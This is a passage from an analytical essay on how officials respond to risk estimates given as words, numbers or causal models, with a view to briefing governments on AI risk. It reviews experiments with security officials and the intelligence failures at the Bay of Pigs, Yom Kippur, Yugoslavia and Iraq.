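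The other 208 officials, at the National War College, considered a drone strike and military aid as well as the hostage rescue. Each scenario had optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions. The table shows how average support changed when numbers replaced words, for these officials and for 1,458 members of the public who took the same survey.

| Proposal | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.92 | −0.98 |
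| Hostage rescue, all versions | −0.32 | −0.74 |
| Drone strike, all versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Aid to local security forces, all versions | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| All proposals | −0.10 | −0.45 |

For the officials, the overall change of −0.10 was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). A difference at least this large would occur about half the time even if the format had no effect. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true average effect between a fall of 0.4 and a rise of 0.2, so numbers did not make these officials much more cautious in general.

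Numbers probably make officials more cautious about the neutral hostage rescue. It was the only one of the nine individual scenarios in which the officials' support changed significantly, and one significant result in nine could well be luck. But the 199 officials at Air University saw the same scenario, and their support fell by a similar amount.

The implications for AI are unclear, because in all three scenarios the proposal was to use force or support it, so caution meant rejecting the proposal. A minister might instead face a proposal to restrict an AI model or one to approve its release. The experiment doesn't show whether numbers make officials wary of any proposal or less willing to gamble with lives. In the first case, numbers could reduce support for both AI proposals. In the second, they could reduce support for the release but increase it for the restriction.

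### Why numbers might make officials cautious

One explanation is that numbers let officials calculate the overall chance of success. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much more encouraging. If officials became more cautious for this reason, the numbers improved their reasoning.

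But the two groups may also have had different probabilities in mind. The researchers converted each word to the middle of its range on a scale with seven equal steps, which makes "unlikely" about 35%. In Mosteller and Youtz's review of how people use such words, "unlikely" typically meant 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. Officials who read the words this way would have thought the raid had a 59% chance of success and was less than half as likely to hurt civilians as the other group believed. That alone might have made them support it more.

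Misreading probably explains only part of the format's effect on decisions. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people made different decisions with words than with numbers, even when they had translated the words into the intended numbers. However, the participants weren't officials, and the differences arose at medium and high probabilities, whereas most estimates of catastrophic AI risk are low.

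Friedman and colleagues also checked whether the numbers had confused participants. Those who saw numbers were slightly more confident in their decisions, though the difference was not significant. The researchers leave open whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another 1,561 members of the public estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven probability words. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used words, and this excess certainty accounted for the difference in accuracy. An official who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, but might choose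 "very likely" from a list of words.

Part of the 14% difference comes from how the researchers turned words into numbers for scoring. When they used the meanings from Mosteller and Youtz's review instead, it fell to 6%. The difference also came mostly from the weakest participants, and the format had no significant effect among officials who scored better than the median. Friedman and colleagues conclude that their results favour numbers on balance, provided that advocates admit the drawback. Governments can reduce this drawback by training the assessors who produce the numbers, but a minister who improvises a percentage in a meeting has probably had no such training.

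### Telling officials how solid the estimate is

A year later, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials at the National War College numerical probabilities and varied what the officials learned about the basis for those numbers. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported terrorist plot.

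The researchers varied four features of the hostage scenario independently and at random. The chance that the hostages were in the compound was either 60% or 75%. The analysts had either "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, and disagreed either minimally or significantly. They said that further investigation either could or could not substantially change their estimate.

Officials were more willing to act when the probability was more favourable, when the analysts agreed and when new information was unlikely to change the estimate. More reliable evidence also seemed to increase support, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Reliability mattered most when officials judged how hard it would be to defend the decision to the public.

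Whether the estimate could change affected willingness to wait more than any other outcome. The table shows average support for waiting, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | New information could change the estimate | New information is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree minimally | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait when more information could help, whether or not the analysts agreed. They became more willing to act when it probably wouldn't help, but mainly if the analysts agreed. This is mostly sensible, although waiting because experts disagree achieves little if nothing the experts could learn would settle their disagreement.

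These results are encouraging because officials' choices depended on the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser described each aspect of confidence in a plain sentence instead of combining them in a label such as "moderate confidence". This may avoid the confusion between confidence and probability that Irwin and Mandel found, but the experiment doesn't establish that the sentences work better, because it didn't test such a label on other officials.

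Assessors seem able to supply the information as well. In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and then rated their evidence, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much their answer could change with further study. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed between questions in consistent ways.

### A reactor in Syria and a compound in Pakistan

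Two presidential decisions suggest that these features of an estimate also matter when the stakes are real. The evidence comes mainly from memoirs and later interviews, so it shows how participants explained the decisions afterwards.

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the Bush administration photographs of what looked like a North Korean nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb it. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how intelligence chiefs tested rival explanations by assigning an independent analyst to argue that the building was a reactor and a separate CIA team to prove that it was something else. The team considered chemical weapons, missiles and a vanity project of Syria's president, but the best alternative it could find was a fake reactor.

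That largely settled what the building was, though not whether it belonged to a weapons programme. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, told Bush that of course it did, according to Hayden's memoir, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote. But the CIA could not find the other parts of a programme, such as a plant to extract plutonium, so Hayden could give the judgement only with "low confidence". Bush answered that his policy on pre-emptive attacks required an imminent threat, that low confidence made a strike very hard to justify, and that the United States would not attack. Israel destroyed the reactor that September.

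The "low-confidence" label is well documented. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that senior intelligence officials described the same judgement to the public. In Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011), Hayden explained that the CIA could think of no other use for the building but chose the label out of caution because so much information was missing.

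The label may not have changed Bush's mind. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), who all took part in the deliberations, write in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* that senior policymakers agreed early on about Syria's intentions and that "the real dispute was what to do". Zenko reports that Bush's main concern was that another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country would endanger American interests. Bush might therefore have refused anyway, and "low confidence" gave him a reason he could state to Olmert.

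In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him numerical estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, and a few said 30% or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

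Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that he could have resolved the confusion with an average. Suppose 40% and 80% are equally plausible. Then the probability to act on is:

(0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 80%) = 60%

Choosing 50% would give extra weight to the lower estimate. In a 2014 KUNC interview, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, Friedman suggested telling the president that the chance was 65% but that personal estimates ranged from 40% to 95%. Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama was calculating odds at all. Kay reads "fifty-fifty" as meaning that Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If so, a better average might not have helped him.

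The numbers were also useful because they led Obama to ask why the estimates differed. He might not have asked if everyone had said that bin Laden was "probably" there. Morell explained that counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Morell recalls that this discussion greatly influenced how the president's choice was framed.

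When officials first raised Abbottabad with Obama in autumn 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By spring they had run out of ways to get it, and further delay gave the occupants more time to notice the surveillance and leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the value of waiting was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed, and that this change was decisive. The numbers and the reasons behind them don't explain the timing of the raid. In Syria, Bush had time to wait, because analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb.

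The evidence about the reactor was stronger than the evidence about bin Laden, and analysts agreed more about it, but the United States attacked only bin Laden's compound. An assessor who reports an AI risk should therefore also tell the minister what harm waiting would do and what the government might learn in the meantime.

### A foreign minister who valued the arguments

*An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes an earlier attempt to give a minister numbers. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was trying to negotiate an agreement between Egypt and Israel, and the CIA had warned of dire consequences if the talks failed. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, doubted the warning and wanted his own analysis. Zvi Lanir led a research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist who later won a Nobel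 prize.

They had 19 analysts, academics and ministry staff estimate the chances of 22 events, including various wars, the loss of Iranian oil and changes of regime in nearby countries. Each person gave one set of estimates assuming the talks succeeded and another assuming they failed. If the cause of failure mattered, they gave a separate estimate for each of four causes. The final report, which had fewer than 2,000 words, gave average probabilities for the events and a few sentences of argument for higher or lower figures.

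The most serious predicted effect of failure was a higher chance of war. When the ministry's director-general saw the figure for war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." The previous war, in 1973, had killed more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers in three weeks. If a new one had been as deadly, a rise of 10 percentage points would have meant about 230 more expected deaths. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think more deeply.

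Allon's reaction is weak evidence for causal models. Only two officials' reactions are on record, nobody gave similar officials a version without numbers, and Lanir and Kahneman published their account 31 years later. They do not say whether Allon changed his position on the talks. He may have ignored these numbers because they were bad. Lanir and Kahneman had always thought the estimates were implausibly close to 50%.

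When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report decades later, they found a worse problem. The experts had said that failed talks would make war more likely, but not that failure would make a change of regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia more likely, although a war would have threatened both regimes. They conclude that the experts had judged only the direct effects of failure.

A causal model would have made this mistake easier to see. Suppose failed talks raised the chance of war by 10 percentage points, and a war would raise the chance of regime change in Jordan by 30 points. Failure would then raise the chance of regime change by 3 points (0.1 × 0.3), even with no direct effect. A Bayesian network with an arrow from war to regime change would have included those 3 points automatically. But an increase that small might not have shown up in the averages of 19 rough guesses, so the experts may have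 been less confused than Lanir and Kahneman think.

Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis after seeing how little the readers cared about the numbers. But he and Lanir recommend short reports with probabilities and crisp arguments, particularly if assessors repeat them. They compare such reports to cockpit dials, which a pilot watches for changes. A minister may not know what to make of a 6% risk from AI, but would probably ask questions if the same assessors had said 2% six months earlier.

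The National Academies chapter *Communication*, on how intelligence analysts should present their work, gives another reason to include the arguments. Officials often need to know why analysts reached a conclusion so that they can explain their own decisions to others. The chapter also advises analysts to state which changes in the world should trigger a new analysis. A causal model can help analysts explain their conclusions and identify those changes.

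### The gist of a number

The director-general's remark fits a theory that the psychologist Valerie Reyna helped develop. According to the theory, people remember some of a message's exact details and also its gist, a simple impression of what it amounts to, but they rely mainly on the gist when they decide. For the director-general, the gist of "10 percent" was apparently "small", even though the figure referred to a war.

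In a standard test, a disease threatens 600 people. Participants choose between a treatment that will save 200 of them and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most choose the certain treatment. But when the choice is between a treatment under which 400 people will die and one with a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, most choose the gamble. The expected number of deaths is 400 in every case.

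Reyna suggests that people reduce the first choice to "save some" or "perhaps save none", and the second to "some die" or "perhaps nobody dies". This explanation is supported by the finding that the wording of the choice has less effect when researchers leave out the words about saving nobody, even though the arithmetic stays the same. Experience does not seem to reduce the effect of wording. In 2014 Reyna and colleagues found that it influenced intelligence agents more than it influenced college students.

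Advocates of this approach advise analysts to state the gist of an estimate and link the number to it, so that readers don't have to work out the gist themselves. But a 5% chance may be high for one danger and low for another, and calling it "a serious risk" can imply a recommendation, as some probability words do.

An assessor can reduce this problem by comparing the probability with a threshold the minister has already accepted. For example, the assessor could write, "We put the chance of a stoppage at 4%, which is four times the level at which the $20 million safeguard pays for itself." The minister can understand this quickly and check the calculation. For a catastrophe with no agreed threshold, the assessor would have to ask for one or give the minister several comparisons. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from laboratory puzzles and medical decisions, so it's uncertain how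 much such sentences would improve a government's choices.

### Stories and data for legislators

Field experiments are closer to how politicians normally receive information, though most measure attention or intentions instead of choices. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one about AI. In late 2021, the researchers and an AI think tank sent about 7,300 American state legislators one of six versions of an email, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank.

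Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the control group to engage with the material, for example by clicking a link or registering for a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by about as much. Legislators engaged more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The experiment suggests that a nontechnical message can get legislators' attention on a technical topic, but engagement doesn't show how they will vote.

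Comparing stories with expert information is also not the same as comparing causal models with probabilities. A story about one wrongful arrest describes what happened, but not how often such arrests happen or which safeguard would have prevented it. A fact sheet can contain expert information without giving any probabilities.

Research on health policy has produced similar results. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a review of experiments, describes one in which policymakers rated how likely they were to use a summary in a decision. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were all between 3.3 and 3.4, whether the summaries were built around data or a story. In another experiment, messages tailored to health departments had no significant effect on how much the departments reported considering research in a recent decision. But the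 departments that received the messages adopted significantly more evidence-based programmes to promote healthy weight in children, so officials' accounts of how they use evidence can be a poor guide to what they do.

The effect of a message may also depend on the reader's party. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* reports that state legislators' responses to emails about child maltreatment differed by party. Schiff and Schiff found no partisan difference when they compared economic and ethical arguments about AI. An assessor who wants both parties to act on a warning can't assume that one format will work for both.

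### The missing trial

No known trial has compared the effects of words, numbers and causal models on officials. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* reports the closest one, in which researchers randomly gave local officials one of four briefs on obesity: a conventional brief, one that presented risks with percentages and graphs, one that told a story, and one that combined the story with the risks. The trial did not test a causal model, and the researchers asked officials how likely they were to use the brief rather than measuring what they chose.

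A suitable trial could use the payment system. Researchers would randomly assign each official one of four assessments: a probability word, a number, a causal model without numbers, or a causal model with a probability for each step and an overall probability. Each official would have a fixed budget and could buy the $20 million safeguard, pay for a staged attack before deciding, spend the money on other defences, or save it.

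Researchers would also need to vary the facts to tell whether a format informs officials or merely persuades them. The table lists four comparisons.

| What the researchers vary | What informed officials should do |
|---|---|
| The chance of a stoppage is 0.9% or 4% | Buy the safeguard more often at 4% |
| The evidence is strong or weak | Ask for a staged attack more often when the evidence is weak |
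| The total is 0.9%, but from Model A or Model B | Worry more about weak defences in Model A and about the spread of capable AI in Model B |
| The causal model is sound or contains a mistake | Rely less on the one with the mistake |

Some of these comparisons favour numbers over words because "remote chance" covers both 0.9% and 4%, so officials who see only the words cannot tell the two risks apart. A fair trial would also include 4% and 15%, to test whether those officials buy the safeguard more often for "highly unlikely" (15%) than for "a remote chance" (4%), as they should.

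The comparison with a faulty causal model matters because a convincing explanation can mislead people even when every fact in it is true. *Causal Narratives* gives the example of parents who learn that depressed teenagers use more social media. If depression causes the heavier use, a ban won't reduce depression. But parents who hear that social media causes depression may impose one, and the correlation will seem to support them. Researchers could give officials a causal model in which the safeguard protects against the wrong step, and count how many still buy the safeguard.

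To test whether the format changes what officials choose, researchers should give them assessments that differ only in format. *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* describes two briefs on anti-smoking programmes, one with personal stories about saving lives and the other with data about saving money. If policymakers prefer one brief, the reason could be either its format or its subject. After officials have chosen, researchers should also ask them what probability they took from the assessment. Otherwise researchers couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of misreading a word.

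If responses vary as much as they did in Friedman and colleagues' experiments, the trial would need about 200 officials per format, or 800 for four formats, to have a good chance of detecting a half-point difference on a seven-point scale. It would need roughly four times as many to test whether one format makes officials more sensitive to the evidence than another, although having each official judge several cases could reduce that number. The cases should cover different decisions about AI, including whether to approve a model's release, because the effect of numbers varied so much between the hostage rescue, the drone strike and military aid.

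Researchers could later repeat the trial with real decisions. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment that randomly assigned state legislators research about pending proposals. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he had met about 75 legislators in one Southern state and prepared briefings on 16 bills. A legislature considering several AI bills could let researchers vary the format of such briefings and record which bills each member supported and when members asked for more evidence.

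## What the reviews of failed estimates found

Nobody can rerun a real decision with the assessment in another format, but governments have investigated several assessments that went badly, and declassified documents show what officials read at the time. Four American and Israeli cases are especially useful: the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, the break-up of Yugoslavia that analysts forecast in 1990, and Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002. Vague wording did some harm but was probably not the main cause of failure in any of them.

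### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

On 3 February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, their evaluation of a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles near Trinidad, Cuba. They thought the landing would probably work if it achieved surprise. "Ultimate success" would then depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, because without either the Cuban army could eventually overcome the exiles. They concluded that the plan had a "fair chance" of ultimate success. The evaluation's author later said that this meant odds of about 30%.

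The Chiefs never defined "ultimate success". In their conclusions it seems to mean overthrowing Castro, but in an annex they also gave a "fair chance" to the smaller goal of holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings. If they had written "30%", Kennedy would still have had to ask which event they meant.

The evidence that the phrase misled Kennedy comes from a book published in 1979. The book, which Friedman and colleagues cite, reports that General Gray, who wrote the evaluation, was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. His regret sounds sincere, but blaming a misunderstood phrase is also convenient for advisers who did not oppose the invasion.

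A bigger problem is that the Chiefs' "fair chance" estimate was for a landing at Trinidad, which Kennedy rejected in March as too "spectacular". The CIA then proposed three quieter landings. The Chiefs preferred the Bay of Pigs among the three but reported that none was as likely to succeed as Trinidad. McNamara and other senior civilians seem to have overlooked this. At Trinidad the exiles could have retreated into the mountains and joined guerrillas. Senior officials still counted on this option for the Bay of Pigs landing on 17 April, though it was practically impossible there.

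The exiles surrendered within three days. The Cuba Study Group (1961), which investigated for Kennedy, blamed a shortage of ammunition. The exiles had wasted some of it, and Castro's aircraft had knocked out two supply ships and driven the others out to sea. Those aircraft had survived because the American government limited its air strikes to hide its involvement, then cancelled the strikes planned for dawn on the day of the landing. The group also criticised officials for not taking the issue to Kennedy and forcefully explaining what the cancellation would probably do.

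So the communication failure the inquiry stressed was about a causal step, not a probability word. The Chiefs had described that step in February, when they wrote that the air strikes could fail if they lacked surprise and that supplies were "marginal at best". A causal model could have presented these warnings together with the odds. Suppose the exiles had a 75% chance of holding a beachhead and, if they did, a 40% chance of setting off a large enough uprising. The chance of success is 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. If cancelling the air strikes cut the first figure to 25%, the chance of success would fall to 10%. These figures are invented, but Kennedy could have asked for real estimates each time he changed the plan.

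The CIA's inspector general came closer to blaming the estimate itself. *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell, January 18* is a reply to a list of the inspector general's charges by the official who had run the operation. One of the charges was a failure "to appraise the chances of success realistically".

### Yom Kippur, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The day before, Israel's military intelligence still called war a "low probability", or even "lower than low". The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, traced this mistake to two linked assumptions known as "the conception". The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

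Analysts used the conception to explain away the warnings. They took the huge Egyptian deployment for an exercise and the Syrian one for a defensive measure. The head of military intelligence was so sure of this that he did not use all his means of collecting information. Only his branch evaluated intelligence in the country, so ministers had no second opinion. Dissent inside the branch was risky. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes an officer who was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

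Before the 1973 war, Israel's leaders correctly understood "low probability" to mean that analysts thought war was very unlikely. A number would only have stated the same error more exactly. The analysts also had a causal model, known as "the conception", which named a condition for war and so implied an indicator to watch. The model came from a good source. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) explains that an informant close to Egypt's leaders had supplied it from their own discussions and documents.

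Israeli analysts did not properly update their assumption that Egypt would wait for certain weapons before going to war. Soviet Scud missiles, which gave Egypt another way to threaten Israeli cities, had arrived in early summer. The analysts argued about the missiles and wrongly concluded that Egypt's army probably could not use them yet. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could also decide to fight before he had all the weapons he wanted.

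Analysts gave too little weight to the possibility that Sadat would try to break a diplomatic deadlock by starting a war he expected to lose. American analysts made the same mistake. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, they reasoned that Arab military weakness would prevent an attack, and did not explore whether leaders might risk defeat for political ends. The agencies' own post-mortem, quoted in Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, called their conclusions "starkly" wrong.

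Listing a limited war to force negotiations as a separate hypothesis would have changed what the evidence meant. Egypt's weakness in the air counted against a war to defeat Israel, but hardly at all against a limited one. ACH has done poorly in trials, but its first step, listing all the reasonable explanations, addresses this mistake, though only if someone thinks of the right explanation.

The commission also blamed military intelligence's promise to the army that it would always give enough warning to call up the reserves. The army planned its defence around this promise and had no detailed plan for its regular troops to hold both fronts alone. The final warning came at about 4:30 on the morning of the attack and gave the start time as 18:00 instead of 14:00. The commission thought the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week. Even a small chance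 of war could have justified one, because the possible loss was so great.

Oren thinks the commission blamed the wrong assumption. In his account, Israel's leaders set aside the "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the attack and acted on the suspicion that war might be close. They still did not call up the reserves, because they trusted the standing army to stop an invasion by itself. The commission found that the leaders did not expect total war until the morning of the attack. The two accounts are partly compatible, since people can take precautions against something they don't expect. If Oren is right, a more accurate probability of war would have changed little, and the leaders needed a better estimate of how their army would fare in an attack.

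### Yugoslavia, 1990

In 1951 American agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" without agreeing on what that meant. Their forecast in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990) was much clearer. They predicted that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and would probably dissolve within two. They expected "intractable and bitter" violence and said that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve the country.

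The analysts also gave their reasons. Tito was dead, the Communist Party had collapsed, and much of the country saw the army as a Serbian institution. Slovenia and Croatia wanted independence or a loose confederation, which Serbia would block. No agency dissented. Treverton and Miles (2015), in *Unheeded Warning of War*, a study for the CIA, report that the first draft had predicted that Yugoslavia would muddle through. Marten van Heuven, the official in charge, had visited Belgrade and found this unconvincing, so he assigned another drafter.

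Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and war followed. The forecast was right about the break-up but wrong about the form of the violence. Analysts had expected a long Albanian revolt in Kosovo that would tie down Serbian forces and so make a full-scale war between the republics "unlikely". The revolt did not happen, so Serbian forces were free to fight elsewhere.

Readers could not easily tell how much the second judgement depended on the first. Even the strength of the Kosovo forecast varied, because the summary page stated that there "will be" an uprising and the key judgements called one "likely". Suppose the analysts had put the chance of a revolt at 80%, and the chance of war between the republics at 20% with a revolt and 70% without one:

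(0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 70%) = 30%

In an invented example, the chance of war is 30%, which "unlikely" describes fairly, but it rises to 70% if Kosovo stays quiet until the spring. A causal model with an indicator could have added this kind of information to an estimate that was already clear and mostly correct.

A different estimate might not have changed American policy, because the one officials received had no visible effect. They were preparing for war with Iraq and worrying about the Soviet Union. James Dobbins, then a senior State Department official, recalled that a crisis a year away was something to deal with later. European governments asked Washington to wait until after Serbia's elections that December, and it did. Some of the most senior readers, including the national security adviser, had served in Yugoslavia and may have found it hard to believe that the country would break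 up.

Officials also complained that the estimate did not offer them any course of action. David Gompert, who worked on Europe at the White House, had wanted an option whose consequences "would not be horrible". Dobbins would have liked the analysts to identify "pressure points". Van Heuven considered this complaint unfair, because the estimate was not meant to judge policy and the agencies would probably not have agreed if they had tried to.

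Both sides have a point, but analysts can describe the likely effects of an option without recommending it. For example, they could have estimated how much worse the fighting would be if European countries recognised Croatia early, or what might happen if those countries failed to act together. Treverton and Miles report that van Heuven himself later regretted not forecasting how Europe would respond to a break-up.

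Readers may have understood the warning and chosen not to act. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, did not think Yugoslavia was important enough to risk American troops, and he still held that view years later. Better information about Kosovo would not have settled whether he was right.

### Iraq, 2002

American agencies wrote *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) in about three weeks, after senators asked to see an estimate before voting on war. They stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They had "high confidence" that it was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes, and "moderate confidence" that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

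The nuclear judgement relied partly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA believed they were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought they probably were not, but agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed with the CIA about the tubes, and saw no compelling case that Iraq had such a programme.

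The State Department's dissent was in the secret version of the estimate, where a careful reader could find it. In the public version, the agencies mentioned that some specialists doubted the CIA's view of the tubes, but claimed that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. They also removed many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that marked claims as judgements.

The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

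The US Senate's intelligence committee (2004), in *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, found that most of the major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. It criticised a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. It also described "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If three judgements each have an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is about 51%.

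The Silberman-Robb Commission (2005), which President Bush appointed, concluded in its *Report to the President* that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed the errors on poor collection, poor analysis and a failure to make clear how much rested on assumptions. The claim about biological weapons depended heavily on a defector codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. The commission also found that the president's daily briefings were more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate.

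In Britain, Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) examined the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq. Officials had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was, so readers could easily think it was stronger than it was. They had also repeated a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining which kind.

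These faults need different remedies. Writing "Iraq has chemical weapons" instead of "Iraq probably has chemical weapons" was a fault of wording that a rule about probability words could correct. No choice of words or numbers could have stopped Curveball from lying. Analysts who assumed that Iraq must still have any weapons it could not account for needed to consider another explanation, such as that Iraq had destroyed them without keeping proper records. The summary needed to include the dissent, because most people, and some officials, read only the summary.

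Friedman and Zeckhauser add that the published reports did not show how much the nuclear judgement relied on Saddam Hussein's past behaviour rather than on new evidence. The reports could have said, for example, "Iraq had these programmes before and has obstructed inspectors since, but we have very little recent evidence." Friedman and Zeckhauser also quote Michael Morell, the CIA official who later gave Obama a lower estimate than most of his colleagues on bin Laden, as saying that the analysts' biggest mistake was not asking how confident they were.

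The political scientist Robert Jervis was more forgiving in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have reversed their conclusion. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes from inspectors, and was behaving as if he still had something to hide. The truth, that he had disarmed but failed to prove it, seemed less plausible at the time.

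Lower certainty could still have mattered, because inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Suppose that if Iraq had stockpiles, there was a 40% chance that several months of inspections would find none. After finding none, someone who began 95% sure that Iraq had stockpiles should still have been 88% sure, while someone who began 60% sure should have fallen to about 38%. An estimate of 60% in October might therefore have become "probably not" by March. Whether this would have stopped the war depends on how much the decision to invade was based on the weapons.

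### Where each case went wrong

The table separates faults in the wording, faults in the evidence, explanations or outcomes that analysts neglected, and problems with how officials received the assessment.

| Case | Wording | Evidence | Missing hypotheses | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs | A "fair chance" of an undefined success | Second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight | Defeat with no retreat to the mountains | Kennedy changed the plan, and officials overlooked the Chiefs' preference for the old one |
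| Yom Kippur | No defined range for "low", but readers understood it | Many warnings, which analysts explained away | A limited war for political ends | Leaders relied on early warning and the standing army |
| Yugoslavia | Mostly clear, with two strengths of forecast for Kosovo | Mostly sound | War between the republics because Kosovo stayed quiet | Officials were busy and saw no good option |
| Iraq | Judgements written as facts | Old, thin and partly invented | Iraq had disarmed but could not or would not prove it | Public versions and briefings lost doubts and dissent |

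The most serious failure was probably a missing hypothesis in 1973, the way the estimate was received in 1990, and weak evidence combined with an untested assumption in 2002. The Bay of Pigs is harder to classify, because the exiles might have lost even if everyone had agreed on the odds.

### Hindsight and the estimates nobody reviewed

People who know the outcome find it hard to remember how uncertain things looked beforehand. Several officials later insisted that the 1990 estimate had told them nothing new about Yugoslavia. Treverton and Miles point out that this had become true by late 1991, after events had confirmed the forecast. According to van Heuven, senior officials called the estimate overblown when it came out.

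Reviewing only failures causes a different problem. Suppose perfectly calibrated analysts give each of 100 possible attacks a "low probability", meaning 10%, and ten of them happen. An inquiry into those ten will find warnings that were dismissed, and may conclude that the analysts were complacent. But they probably dismissed similar warnings in many of the other 90 cases, and were right. Unless the inquiry also examines some of those cases, it can't tell whether the analysts used a bad method or were unlucky.

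The record can look quite different when it includes estimates that didn't fail. American agencies produced 34 estimative reports on Yugoslavia between 1948 and 1990, and Treverton and Miles count only one major surprise, the country's expulsion from the Soviet bloc in 1948. Many of the judgements were that little would change, which is often a safe forecast. Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian analysts is better evidence, because they scored both the forecasts that failed and those that didn't.

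A successful warning can look like a mistake. In Oren's account, if Israel had learned of the attack and mobilised, Sadat could have called it off and mocked the Israelis for panicking. An inquiry might then have criticised military intelligence for an expensive false alarm. A government that heeds a warning about AI and prevents a disaster could face the same complaint.

Reviews can also lead later analysts to over-correct. Western agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and Butler thought an over-reaction to such errors had encouraged worst-case estimates in 2002. After Iraq, caution led the CIA to give only "low confidence" to its judgement about the purpose of the Syrian reactor.

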